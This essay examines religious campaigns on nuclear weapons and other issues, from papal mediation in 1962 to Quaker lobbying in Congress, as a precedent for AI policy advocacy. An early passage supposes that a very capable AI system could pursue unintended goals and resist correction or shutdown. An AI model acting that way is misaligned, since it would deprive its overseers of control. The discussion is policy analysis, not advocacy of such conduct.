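# Religious Mobilization in Past Peace and Technology Campaigns as a Precedent for AI

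## What religious mobilization is and how its effects can be judged

Religious mobilization is the use of a religious body's people, buildings, money, teaching or standing to change public policy. In the nineteenth-century United States it contributed to the movements against slavery and alcohol. Since 1945 churches and other religious bodies have campaigned on nuclear weapons, landmines, apartheid, the debts of poor countries, climate change and genetic engineering. Some of these campaigns came shortly before a law or treaty that the campaigners had asked for, and others had little identifiable effect. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a major papal teaching letter, to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, so the record of these earlier campaigns is now relevant to AI.

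Campaigners use "AI risk" to mean severe, large-scale harm from advanced AI. It could come from misuse, such as using a system to design a weapon or attack a power grid, or from an accident in a role where failure kills people. It could also come from loss of control, if a very capable system pursued goals its makers never intended and nobody could correct it or shut it down. The policies campaigners ask for vary widely in strictness. Mandatory testing would require developers to check a system for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Licensing would bar companies from building the most powerful systems without a government's permission. A pause would halt work on more powerful systems for a set time, or until agreed safety conditions are met. A treaty would bind several countries to common limits, with some way of checking compliance, because a country that stops alone may fear that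 its rivals will carry on.

### What religious bodies bring to a campaign

Anna Peterson, who writes on religion and social movements, notes that religion often supports established power, both practically and symbolically. But a religious body that decides to campaign starts with assets that a new secular group would have to build from nothing.

Most of these resources are found in the congregation, a local body of worshippers that meets regularly. The sociologist Rhys Williams (2012), in *Religious Social Movements in the Public Sphere*, lists meeting places, recognized leaders, the ability to raise money and connections to many parts of a town. He puts the most weight on personal networks. People usually join a movement because someone they know draws them in, and members of a congregation already know one another and are used to doing things together. In Montgomery, Alabama, several African-American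 churches ran the car pools that kept the bus boycott of 1955–56 going. Even where the clergy do not lead, they often let organizers make announcements during worship, which shows worshippers that the cause is respectable.

*Disruptive Religion* (Smith 1996), a standard work on the subject, collects case studies ranging from Solidarity in Poland to the struggle against apartheid. Christian Smith assembled it to fill what he saw as a gap in research on social movements. Aldon Morris's chapter explains how Black churches in the American South mobilized people. News from the pulpit spread quickly, and churchgoers trusted it. City-wide alliances of ministers included the pastors of laborers, housemaids and professionals, so when an alliance backed a protest, each pastor could bring out his own part of the community. In March 1956 one such alliance drew five thousand people to a mass meeting in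 New Orleans, and meetings in the city that year raised $3,000 for the Montgomery boycott.

Who pays clergy also affects what they dare to do. Morris describes how Black congregations paid their ministers' salaries, which protected the ministers from pressure by white employers. Williams found that the same dependence made pastors cautious in conservative Protestant churches that opposed abortion, since a political quarrel that split the congregation could cost them their income. These pastors tended to tolerate activists without leading them. In churches with bishops, a sympathetic bishop can move an activist priest to a campus or office job, where fewer parishioners will object. To judge whether clergy are likely to speak out, it therefore helps to know who can punish them for it and whether those people agree with the cause.

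National and international religious bodies above the congregation hold membership lists, employ staff and can send one message to thousands of pulpits. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has diplomatic relations with states and can sign treaties. The World Council of Churches, founded in 1948, links Protestant, Anglican, Orthodox and other churches across borders. Leaders of such bodies can often meet a minister or president, partly because they have moral authority, meaning that others give weight to their judgement of right and wrong without being compelled to. Williams observes that Americans presume religion to be disinterested, an advantage industry lobbies lack.

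Churches may also train their members for politics without meaning to. *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) explains political participation by three resources: time, money and civic skills, meaning the abilities to communicate and organize that political activity requires. Adults continue to develop these skills at work, in voluntary organizations and in churches and synagogues. A woman who has chaired a parish committee, for example, can chair a campaign meeting. The three scholars found that these resources had powerful effects on overall political activity. They drew on a survey of more than 15,000 Americans, according to *The Wilson Quarterly*'s review of their book *Voice and Equality*.

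The role of church-learned skills in political participation is less certain. Djupe and a co-author reanalyzed the 1990 Citizen Participation Study and found that, among people active in religious institutions, skills gained in church did not directly affect political participation. Being recruited did, and so did coming to see one's church activity as having political consequences. In a later summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Schlozman, Verba and Brady themselves emphasize recruitment, writing that activism grows as friends, relatives, co-workers and fellow church members invite one another to take part. They add that this can widen class differences among activists.

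If recruitment matters more than training, a church that nobody asks to mobilize is of little use to a campaign, however capable its members. In *Acts of Faith*, the political scientist David Campbell makes a related point about white evangelical Protestants in the United States. Their churches demand so much time that they pull members away from wider civic life, but the dense networks of friends formed there allow occasional rapid and intense mobilization. Someone who sees only these bursts will overestimate how active the churches are in civic life the rest of the time.

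### Why a count of religious campaigns does not measure influence

Sandra Tombe of the United States Institute of Peace reports that 58 percent of 183 nonviolent campaigns between 1945 and 2013 had at least one religious dimension that contributed to them, the figure people quote most often on this subject. The researchers looked for six such dimensions: ideas, people, institutions, symbols, spirituality and external support. All 183 campaigns had what the researchers call maximalist goals, meaning they sought to overthrow a regime or expel a foreign army.

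People tend to overstate this figure when they repeat it. Stephan (2025), in *The 6 Superpowers that Faith Communities bring to nonviolent Struggle*, writes that religion played a "prominent role" in 58 percent of major campaigns, but a campaign needed only one of six religious dimensions to be counted, which is a much lower bar. Protesters in Hong Kong sang hymns in 2019 partly because police find religious gatherings harder to break up, and a campaign can have a religious element of that kind without churches taking part as institutions.

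Even a strict count would not settle whether religion had an effect. Most people in most countries belong to some religion, so religion is likely to appear in most mass campaigns, including the ones that failed. Measuring its effect requires a comparison. Tombe found that movements with the support of religious institutions were more than twice as likely to reach their goals as movements without it. But only 16 movements had such support, so a few different outcomes would noticeably change the ratio, and most of the 16 had links to the Catholic Church. Churches may also be more likely to back a movement that already looks strong, or to be strong in countries where the regime is weak. USIP lists religion's effect on success or failure as an open question. Toppling a dictator is also a different task from persuading an elected government to ratify a treaty, which is closer to what most religious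 peace campaigns have attempted.

### Five results

A campaign can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so "did it work?" is too blunt a question. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, divide the making of a law into agenda-setting, content, passage and implementation, and ask about a movement's influence on each. A religious campaign needs a slightly longer scale, which begins before the agenda and ends after the law:

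1. Access to decision-makers. Officials receive the religious body's representatives and hear them out.
2. Agenda-setting. Decision-makers take up the issue, whatever they then do about it.
3. Adoption of a policy. A government passes a law or joins a treaty, or a company changes its conduct, on terms reasonably close to the demand.
4. Implementation. Officials spend the money, destroy the weapons or enforce the rules.
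5. Change in the problem itself. Fewer people step on mines, for example, or a poor country spends less on creditors and more on schools.

Protest has its greatest influence at the agenda stage, according to the studies that Amenta and colleagues review. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf's work on American protest and arms talks also gives religious campaigns reason to take that stage seriously. Adoption is harder because it depends on policy gatekeepers, the officials or legislators who can block a measure. Joshua Busby, another political scientist, has worked out conditions under which a moral appeal wins them over. Williams writes that religious movements also repeatedly stumble when they move from expressing moral outrage to crafting policy, because members who regard the cause as a moral absolute see compromise as betrayal. If he is right, religious campaigns should do better on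 the first two results than on the third.

Success on one measure does not guarantee success on another. Legislators sometimes grant a one-time symbolic benefit, mainly to reassure onlookers. Movements with far-reaching aims may miss their stated goal and still win substantial gains for the people they represent. A small American campaign had similarly mixed results. In the 1950s, members of the Catholic Worker, a pacifist movement founded by Dorothy Day and Peter Maurin in 1933, refused to take shelter during New York City's compulsory air raid drills, and some went to jail. By 1960, according to *Peace Movements and Religion in the United States* (2019), nearly 2,000 people were gathering in Central Park when the sirens sounded, and the city eventually ended the drills. But the protesters' real target was preparation for nuclear war, and the American and Soviet arsenals kept growing.

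A campaign can also leave its cause worse off on any of the five results. Amenta and colleagues mention backlashes such as repression and heavier policing, and *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* adds outcomes directly contrary to a movement's demands.

### What would have happened without the churches

A campaign that gets what it demanded may not have caused the outcome. The political scientist Marco Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, called this the principal difficulty in studying what movements achieve. In Leipzig, East Germany, a demonstration in January 1989 drew 150 to 200 people. From October, Monday marches from the Nikolai church drew between 110,000 and 450,000, and the Communist regime fell. But Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in Moscow and cracks in the Communist alliance had already weakened the regime, and Giugni thinks it arguable that the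 crowds would never have grown so large without those changes. He also discusses the 1995 boycott of Shell, in which drivers protested the company's plan to destroy an old oil installation, the Brent Spar, in the North Sea. Shell gave way within weeks, but Giugni says that even in this seemingly simpler case one cannot rule out in advance that a third party, perhaps a politician, changed the company's mind.

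To judge how much churches influenced a policy, we have to ask whether the policy would have come without the campaign, and whether the campaign would have been as strong without the churches. If the answer to either question is yes, the churches deserve little credit for the policy.

It is hard to judge how religious the campaign against nuclear testing in the late 1950s was, or how much effect it had. In 1957 Quakers at the Chicago branch of the American Friends Service Committee, their peace and relief organization, called a meeting to form a committee against hydrogen bomb tests. The committee soon merged its efforts with two other groups, both started with money from Quaker donors. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, worked on public opinion, and the Committee for Nonviolent Action took direct action. SANE ran a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* that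 November, received 2,500 inquiries within a few weeks, and had 130 chapters and 25,000 members by the summer of 1958. That summer activists sailed toward the American test zone in the Pacific, and one yacht got about 120 kilometers inside it before the Coast Guard made an arrest. In August President Eisenhower announced that American tests would stop on October 31.

Other events make the sequence less persuasive. The Soviet Union had suspended its own atmospheric tests that spring, which gave Eisenhower a diplomatic reason to respond. A Gallup poll found that only 29 percent of Americans favored a moratorium, so he was not giving in to a majority. *Peace Movements and Religion in the United States* fairly describes the exact influence of the two groups as "difficult to gauge". The treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water came only in 1963, after the Cuban missile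 crisis had added another motive. The Quaker share is even harder to isolate, because many SANE members were not Quakers. Without Quaker money, the group might have found other donors, or it might have started a year later and missed its opportunity.

Nearly every large religious campaign has belonged to a broad coalition, which makes its separate effect harder to judge. Churches, scientists, unions and secular peace groups press the same officials in the same months. Their memberships often overlap, since a Methodist who joins the antinuclear group SANE is counted by both organizations. Politicians' own accounts do not settle the question, because a senator may prefer to credit a bishop's letter for his decision rather than an opinion poll.

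Scholars also disagree about how much movements matter in general. Some hold that they bring about most of the important political change, others that they rarely matter much beside parties, institutions and public opinion, and Amenta and colleagues conclude that the question is unsettled. Most of the evidence consists of case studies of the largest movements, which reveal little about the typical one. Records that officials made at the time are better evidence than later recollections, and a comparison between places where churches campaigned hard and places where they did not is better evidence than an account of one place. Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies past movements for lessons in advocacy, argues that causal conclusions from any single historical case remain quite uncertain, and that a pattern recurring across several movements is much stronger evidence.

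### The cases

| Date | Demand | Religious actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 onward | Rights for conscientious objectors, arms control, lower military spending | Quakers, Mennonites and the Church of the Brethren (the historic peace churches) |
| 1962–1963 | A negotiated end to the Cuban missile crisis, then disarmament | Pope John XXIII |
| Early 1980s | A nuclear freeze: a joint American and Soviet halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons | Protestant denominations, Catholic parishes and bishops, Jewish groups, peace churches |
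| 1983 | Moral limits on nuclear strategy | The Catholic bishops of the United States |
| 1971 onward | Company withdrawal from apartheid South Africa; later, disclosure and oversight of AI by technology companies | The Episcopal Church, Catholic orders and other religious investors |
| 1980 onward | Federal oversight of genetic engineering, then limits on research with human embryos | Protestant, Catholic and Jewish bodies; later, evangelical groups |
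| 1990s–2017 | Treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons | The Holy See, the World Council of Churches, Catholic and Protestant peace groups |
| 1996–2000 | Cancellation of the poorest countries' unpayable debts | Churches and aid agencies in the Jubilee 2000 coalition, Pope John Paul II |
| 2015 | An international agreement to limit climate change | Pope Francis, the Holy See, interfaith groups |

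Most of these campaigns are famous, which biases the sample. Campaigns that went nowhere leave fewer records and attract fewer historians, so the average religious campaign probably achieved less than the average one in this table. The demands also differ in how much they required of the people who had to agree. Debt relief campaigners asked rich governments to write off loans that the poorest countries could barely repay, while freeze campaigners asked two armed rivals to stop at the same time and to trust, or verify, that the other had stopped.

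## Papal mediation: the Cuban missile crisis and Pacem in terris

In October 1962, while the United States and the Soviet Union were close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, Pope John XXIII broadcast an appeal to all governments to keep talking. Some Catholic writers credit him with helping the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to back down. A few private citizens and Vatican officials arranged the appeal by telephone, and no congregations marched or wrote letters for it. One of the organizers, the American editor Norman Cousins, then carried messages between the pope, Khrushchev and President Kennedy in the months before the nuclear test ban of 1963. Any influence the pope had came almost entirely from his access to the people in charge.

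### The telephone calls from Andover

On the evening of 22 October, Kennedy announced on television that the Navy would stop Soviet weapons shipments to Cuba, a blockade he called a quarantine. That same evening, a conference of private American and Soviet citizens opened in Andover, Massachusetts. It was the third in a series meant to produce informal understandings that the two governments might use. Cousins, who edited the magazine *Saturday Review* and had helped found SANE, attended.

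*The improbable triumvirate* (Cousins, 1971) recounts how Father Félix Morlion, a Dominican priest who headed Pro Deo University in Rome, came to Andover and argued that each side could accept from an outsider a proposal that it would reject from its enemy. After confiding in members of both delegations, he telephoned the Vatican. A few hours later he reported that the pope wanted to help if both governments agreed, and he proposed that the Soviet Union halt its military shipments and the United States lift the blockade.

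Cousins telephoned Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, who consulted the president. Kennedy welcomed the pope's offer but said the plan did not address the main issue, the missiles already in Cuba. A Soviet delegate telephoned Moscow and reported that Khrushchev fully accepted the plan, which would have left his missiles in place.

Other accounts differ on who called whom. *John XXIII and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a blogger's summary of Meriol Trevor's biography of the pope, reports that Cousins himself telephoned the Vatican on 24 October. John worried about offending the Soviets, and Cousins assured him that each side could check the terms before publication. According to the Brazilian institute IHU (2022), the Vatican asked a Dominican priest to make the inquiries. In all three versions, both governments knew of the pope's plan before he spoke.

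John broadcast his appeal in French on 25 October. In the Vatican's text, *Message du Pape Jean XXIII pour la paix* (1962), he begs all governments to hear humanity's cry for peace. He asks them to continue negotiating and to accept talks at every level and at any time. He does not mention Cuba, the missiles or the blockade. He took the central passage, about an "anguished cry" rising from every part of the world, from a speech he had given to diplomats on 12 October. Bordoni (2022), in *12 October 1962*, sets that speech amid the unfolding crisis, but Kennedy learned of the missiles only on 16 October. Consultation with both governments had removed every specific term from the appeal, which left neither side with grounds to object or any particular action to take.

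*Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, printed the appeal the next day under a headline taken from its text, according to Crisis Magazine's *A War Prevented*. This was a striking change, because Soviet writers had spent years attacking John's predecessor, Pius XII, as a warmonger.

### Whether the appeal helped to end the crisis

Crisis Magazine argues that the pope's appeal let Khrushchev withdraw as a man of peace instead of a coward. Fausto Gasparroni, a journalist who covers the Vatican, told Rome Reports that it influenced Khrushchev's decision to turn his ships around. The dates rule out most of Gasparroni's claim. *Unsung Mediator*, a study based on American and United Nations records, shows that on 24 October, the day before the pope spoke, Kennedy's advisers discussed the many Soviet ships that had already turned back.

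The face-saving argument is more plausible, but it fits U Thant, the acting secretary general of the United Nations, better than it fits the pope. On the afternoon of 24 October, U Thant wrote to both leaders proposing that arms shipments and the blockade both stop for two to three weeks. This was nearly the same plan as Morlion's, and American officials disliked it for the same reason. Late that night, Kennedy wanted to give the Soviets a way to stop their remaining ships without looking humiliated, so his officials drafted a second message for U Thant to send as his own. The American ambassador gave him the typed page on the morning of 25 October, and U Thant sent the message that afternoon almost word for word. Khrushchev accepted the first proposal that day and the second by the next morning. Historians can follow each step in cables, letters and the typed page, which survives in the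 UN archives, but there is no comparable record for the pope.

*Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, contains two officials' notes from the 25 October meeting of the Presidium, the inner leadership of the Soviet party. Khrushchev told his colleagues that if the Soviets fired, the Americans would fire too, and he proposed removing missiles in return for a pledge not to attack Cuba. The leaders also agreed to accept U Thant's proposal. The pope's name appears in neither set of notes. The notes are terse and omit the time of the meeting, so Khrushchev may already have heard the broadcast, but the reasons he gave were military and diplomatic.

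On 27 October, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Khrushchev added a demand that the United States close its bases in Turkey and Pakistan, though it agreed only to remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's public reply offered the pledge not to invade Cuba and did not mention Turkey, while his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Turkish missiles would be removed. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles on 28 October. His letter that day, in the State Department's later extract, cited Kennedy's promise not to invade. If the pope's appeal had softened Khrushchev on the 25th, it is odd that he asked for more two days later. The American concessions fit the timing much better than the appeal does.

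Cousins could not consider the trade involving American missiles in Turkey when he published his article in 1971, or his book of the same title in 1972, because Kennedy's circle was still keeping it secret. Sorensen admitted only in 1989 that he had edited the explicit deal out of Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis. In a recollection held by the National Security Archive, Sorensen gives much of the credit to Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who advised Kennedy to answer Khrushchev's first letter and ignore the second.

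Cousins's memory also needs checking on smaller points. He dates the opening at Andover to 21 October, minutes before Kennedy's address, but the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI* dates the address to 22 October. According to Cousins, the pope said that the fate of all peoples, not just Americans and Russians, was at stake, but John named neither country.

Cousins's best evidence is what Khrushchev told him that December. In the article, Khrushchev expresses appreciation for what the pope did during "the Cuban week." Marc Weingarten, in *'Norman Cousins' Review*, quotes a stronger version from Cousins's personal account, in which Khrushchev volunteers that the appeal had "considerable weight in his thinking." But Khrushchev was speaking to the pope's messenger when he wanted better relations with the Vatican, and he had nothing to lose by praising the pope. The appeal may have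 made retreat a little easier to explain to the Soviet public. Nothing in the surviving records suggests the crisis would have ended differently without it.

### Archbishop Slipyj's release

Morlion used the goodwill from the appeal to propose direct contact between Rome and Moscow, with Cousins as the go-between. Kennedy had no objection. In Rome in December 1962, Vatican officials told Cousins that the mission must remain secret and that all sides would probably have to disown it if it became public. Cardinal Augustin Bea suggested testing Soviet intentions by asking for the release of Archbishop Josyf Slipyj, head of the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, whom the Soviets had held for about eighteen years.

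Khrushchev at first refused to release Slipyj, predicting headlines about red torture and damage to relations with the Vatican. Cousins answered that the pope wanted only to let an old man finish his life in a seminary, not to make propaganda. Khrushchev said he would think about it. Soon after Cousins returned home, by his account, the Soviet ambassador told him that Khrushchev had personally ordered the release. Slipyj reached Rome in February 1963. John gave Cousins a medal to pass on to anyone he thought deserved it. Cousins gave it to Khrushchev, who said he kept it on his desk and, when party officials visited, dropped it on the floor until they asked what it was.

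Slipyj's release is the best-documented success of the papal channel. Earlier efforts to free him had failed for years, and this one succeeded within weeks of a direct request to Khrushchev, the only person who could grant it. Releasing one elderly prisoner was also a small concession, and the conditions of worship that Cousins raised in the same conversation were a far larger matter.

### What *Pacem in terris* argued

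Pope John XXIII was dying of cancer when he issued the encyclical *Pacem in terris* ("Peace on Earth") on 11 April 1963. He challenged the usual defense of nuclear arsenals, that peace depends on an equal balance of arms. On that reasoning, he wrote, each side must match every increase by the other, so the arms race has no natural end. He accepted that the weapons deter war, but he feared that an unintended war could begin by chance and that continued testing could endanger life on earth.

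John XXIII called on both sides to reduce their stockpiles at the same time, ban nuclear weapons and agree on disarmament with effective mutual inspection. He believed that lasting peace had to rest on trust, and that in the atomic age it no longer made sense to use war to right an injustice. He did not settle whether a government may keep threatening nuclear retaliation until the others disarm, a question the American bishops took up in their 1983 letter.

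John also distinguished a false philosophy from the political movements that grow out of it, because movements change and may contain something good. Catholics could therefore work with Communists for peace without accepting Communism. Khrushchev praised the encyclical in *Pravda* on 24 April, and Dimitri Cavalli notes in *The Fortnightly Review* that his summary was accurate. It included the calls for an end to the arms race, a halt to nuclear tests and disarmament under international control.

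Much of Pacem in terris repeated earlier teaching. Cavalli counts 34 citations of Pius XII among its 73 endnotes, and Pius had called for an end to nuclear testing in his Christmas message of 1955. Both powers went on testing. When John made similar demands, Khrushchev was looking for agreements with Washington, and Cavalli thinks he hoped a friendly pope would influence Kennedy, a Catholic. If that failed, he could at least claim to be closer to the pope than Kennedy was.

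### The test ban

Cousins's influence is easier to document on the test ban than in the missile crisis. Before his first trip, Kennedy asked him at the White House to assure Khrushchev that the president wanted better relations and a test ban. Khrushchev replied that he would go more than halfway. Five days later he sent Kennedy a long letter devoted to the test ban, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *Looking Back*.

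The talks soon stalled over inspections. Khrushchev believed Kennedy would accept two to four a year on Soviet territory and had persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three, so he felt cheated when Kennedy asked for more. In March 1963 Kennedy spent 80 minutes with Cousins and asked him to go back to Khrushchev. After talking with Cousins for six hours in April, Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding, but said the next move was Kennedy's.

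Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a speech offering the Russians an end to the Cold War, and Sorensen drew on Cousins's draft in writing it. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June, a week after the pope's death. He announced new talks in Moscow and a halt to American tests in the atmosphere. Negotiators agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. The negotiators avoided the quarrel over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the ban.

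Wittner takes Khrushchev's words from Cousins's own book, which is a weakness, but other evidence supports the story. Cousins's letter of 30 April proposing the speech survives in Sorensen's papers. Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide, wrote that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech on its own initiative. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and took part in the test ban discussions, thought the April meeting with Khrushchev "helped to make history."

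This evidence shows much more about Cousins's influence than the pope's. John gave Cousins the occasion for his first meeting with Khrushchev, but Kennedy's government sent him to the second, and he already had contacts on both sides through SANE and the conferences. Wittner mentions the pope only as the man who asked Cousins to see Khrushchev. *Pacem in terris* may have made a treaty more respectable to Catholics and easier for Khrushchev to praise, but four months before it appeared, Kennedy and Khrushchev had both told Cousins they wanted a test ban.

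### When a papal mediator can help

Both sides must accept a mediator, and whether they do depends on their interests as well as his character. Khrushchev could treat John as a friend of peace even though John's teaching on Communism was close to that of Pius, whom Soviet writers had vilified. Soviet approval also caused problems for the Vatican. A Soviet newspaper praised the appeal as proof that the pope was turning against the West, and Cousins warned Khrushchev that the Vatican would have to dissociate itself from any further claims of this kind.

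The method also works best when few people make the decisions. A review on History News Network quotes Voorhees, who has written on the crisis, as saying that Kennedy and Khrushchev personally directed all key decisions and felt free to overrule their closest advisers. It was therefore enough to persuade two men, whereas a mediator has much less to offer when a legislature or dozens of companies must decide. Both leaders must also already want to step back, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did by 25 October. The mediator then gives them a way to do so without presenting it as surrender.

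The Holy See's mediation between Argentina and Chile was far more formal. The two countries disputed three small islands near the southern tip of South America. Arbitrators awarded them to Chile in 1977, but Argentina rejected the decision, and in December 1978 its military government was about to invade. John Paul II sent Cardinal Antonio Samoré to both capitals. On 8 January 1979 the two governments signed a request for papal mediation and promised not to use force. This written record makes the pope's part in averting war much easier to establish than in 1962.

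The pope proposed a settlement to Argentina and Chile in December 1980. Chile accepted it, but Argentina's generals did not. The two countries reached an agreement only after Argentina had lost the Falklands war and returned to civilian rule. Argentine voters backed the treaty in a referendum in November 1984, and the two countries signed it at the Vatican four days later.

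## Permanent religious lobbies: the Quakers and the other historic peace churches

Papal mediation depends on a crisis and a pope willing to step in, but the Quakers have kept paid lobbyists in Washington since 1943, including through long periods when few voters were thinking about nuclear weapons. Like the other historic peace churches, the Mennonites and the Church of the Brethren, they teach that war is wrong, which most members of Congress do not accept. They have fewer than 100,000 members in the United States, too few to threaten a senator's re-election, so their influence has to come from knowledge, persistence and the trust of people who disagree with them about war.

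### The organizations

American Quakers founded the American Friends Service Committee in 1917 to do relief work in Europe and support conscientious objectors. Its board members come from several Quaker bodies and no single body controls it, which has given its staff a good deal of freedom. In the 1930s the staff of its Peace Section turned to American policy. The committee's best-known pamphlet, *Speak Truth to Power* (1955), argued that military power could no longer provide security and was incompatible with freedom. In 1980 the committee was one of four groups that published the call for a nuclear freeze, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

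The Quaker United Nations Office has staff in New York and Geneva and represents Quakers worldwide. It is known for inviting diplomats from opposing governments to small private meetings that nobody may quote afterwards, so the diplomats can explore a compromise without committing their governments. Because of the same rule, outsiders have almost no way to find out whether a meeting changed anything.

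Among the historic peace churches, the Quakers' Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL) does most of the lobbying of Congress. It grew out of a smaller committee that worked in 1940 with the officials drafting the conscription law. TriCollege Libraries' *Friends Committee on National Legislation Records* gives that committee much of the credit for the law's broader protection of religious objectors. Fifty-two Quakers from 15 yearly meetings, the regional bodies to which congregations belong, founded FCNL in Richmond, Indiana, in June 1943. E. Raymond Wilson, who had spent twelve years in the American Friends Service Committee's Peace Section, ran it until 1962. Only four people have led it since.

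American tax law limits how much a church or charity may lobby, so FCNL is a separate organization, and donors cannot deduct their gifts to it. Its lobbying arm spent $1.5 million in the year to June 2012 and $4.3 million in the year to June 2024, according to ProPublica's *Friends Committee On National Legislation*. FCNL's *Speaking Up for Peace, Justice, and Our Democratic System* (2026) reports that it and its education fund together had 57 staff at the end of 2025, and they raised $8.5 million that fiscal year. FCNL gets about an eighth of its revenue from bequests and has an endowment of $11.5 million, and this income depends less than most on whether nuclear weapons are in the news.

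The Mennonite Central Committee, a relief agency, opened a Washington office in 1968, and the Church of the Brethren also has a small one. Delegates to an Annual Conference set Brethren policy. In 1982 they answered three queries about nuclear weapons with *A Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which repeated that all war is sin, endorsed the freeze as a first step and encouraged members to write to Congress. It also asked the United States to cut its defense spending and its nuclear stockpile by ten percent without waiting for the Soviet Union, a step few politicians in either party would have supported.

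### How FCNL chooses its issues

Every two years FCNL asks Quaker congregations across the country what it should lobby on. Each group may suggest up to five priorities, each in 30 words or fewer. For the Congress that opened in January 2025, FCNL (2024) received more than 1,300 recommendations from 274 groups and individuals. A 13-member Policy Committee reads them all. According to FCNL's *Priorities Process* (2026), the committee considers whether each concern fits established Quaker positions, whether FCNL has the staff and money for it, what other groups are doing and how Congress is likely to act. The committee then takes a list to the General Committee, about 200 Friends who can accept it or ask for changes.

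The process gives the lobbyists a clear mandate, though from a small number of people. It also makes it hard to leave any issue out. The draft in FCNL's *Legislative Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026) has seven items, ranging from climate change to campaign finance. Nuclear weapons share one item with military spending, foreign military aid and decisions about going to war.

### Working methods

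*A Lobby* (Littleton, 1949), an early student study of FCNL, described the group's method as "quiet influence." The staff persuaded legislators in person, mailed a monthly newsletter from Washington, toured nine western states and ran seminars on political action. Littleton wrote that this work, done jointly with church, farm, labor and school groups, defeated a plan for compulsory military training. Because so many groups opposed the plan, FCNL's own contribution is impossible to isolate.

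Visits by constituents are now a large part of FCNL's lobbying. Its staff held 583 lobbying meetings in 2025, and its supporters made 841 visits to 272 congressional offices, 119 of them Republican. More than half of the supporters' visits came from Advocacy Teams, local volunteer groups that FCNL trains and that lobby together on one campaign a year. FCNL started seven teams in 2015 to support the nuclear agreement with Iran, and there are now 138. In *Annual Report FY 2025*, Amor (2025) argues, plausibly, that the teams might matter because most constituents lobby on domestic issues, so volunteers who know a foreign policy question well stand out. But Amor writes for FCNL and supports this only with examples. Comparing similar offices that the teams did and did not visit would give stronger evidence.

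FCNL's people also testify as experts. Wilson's papers, in the Swarthmore College Peace Collection, include his testimonies to Congress from 1944 to 1971, according to a finding aid on the Penn Libraries website. In the 1970s Sam and Miriam Levering worked on the Law of the Sea Treaty from FCNL's office, and the American ambassador Elliot Richardson later thanked them warmly for their persistence. The Leverings had access and respect, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

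Much of the work happens inside coalitions. Wilson co-chaired the disarmament group of a wider alliance on foreign and military policy, according to TriCollege Libraries' *E. Raymond Wilson Papers*. During the Vietnam War, FCNL called meetings of churches and peace groups and briefed people who came to Washington to lobby. Later its nuclear lobbyist, David Culp, ran a calendar of nuclear policy events with about 14,000 subscribers. Culp and his assistant were two of the four registered lobbyists on nuclear weapons on Capitol Hill, according to FCNL's *David Culp*. If so, they could have been important to other arms control groups even if they had less influence on the Senate.

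### The arms control agency, 1961

Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961. Letters listed in TriCollege Libraries' *Box DG 047* show that FCNL was in touch with the officials involved. Wilson congratulated one woman on joining the staff of John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and told another official what the churches were doing about disarmament. A colleague asked the head of civil defense to justify a television claim that nine in ten Americans would survive an all-out nuclear attack.

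These letters prove little more than access. According to *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*, Hubert Humphrey and John Kennedy championed the agency as senators. Kennedy proposed it as president, and Congress approved it by large majorities. Krepon's *ACDA* describes how McCloy oversaw the drafting of the law. The agency would almost certainly have been created without the Quakers. FCNL seems to agree, since its online list of historical highlights includes the Peace Corps for 1961 but not the agency. The agency was also weakened after the 1972 elections, when it lost a fifth of its employees and a third of its budget, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches*.

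### Nuclear testing

The Quakers' clearest contribution to the campaign against nuclear testing was at its start, when the Service Committee's Chicago branch and Quaker donors helped to found the groups that campaigned in the late 1950s. By the time of the 1963 treaty, they were one of many groups involved. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) describes the strike that began that movement, which an estimated 50,000 women in 60 cities joined on a single day in November 1961. The Senate approved the treaty with 14 votes to spare, so it is hard to argue that any one lobby decided the outcome.

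The American moratorium on nuclear testing, adopted in 1992, shows how loosely organizations assign credit. FCNL lists it among Culp's successes, but he was probably working elsewhere at the time, since he died in 2017 and FCNL's obituary says he worked there for "more than 15 years." Arms Control Association's *Honoring 25 Years on the Arms Control Front Lines* credits the association's director, Daryl Kimball, who was at Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1992. Both men may have helped, but Culp's part in the moratorium is weak evidence of what FCNL achieved.

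From 1997 Kimball led a coalition of 17 large organizations that pressed for a treaty banning all nuclear tests, including those underground. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Experienced lobbyists worked in both 1992 and 1999, but in 1999 they faced a Republican majority that opposed the treaty.

### New START, 2010

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's forces. The Senate approved it on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. FCNL writes that it directed the advocacy that led to ratification. This is its boldest claim about nuclear weapons and the one with the best outside support.

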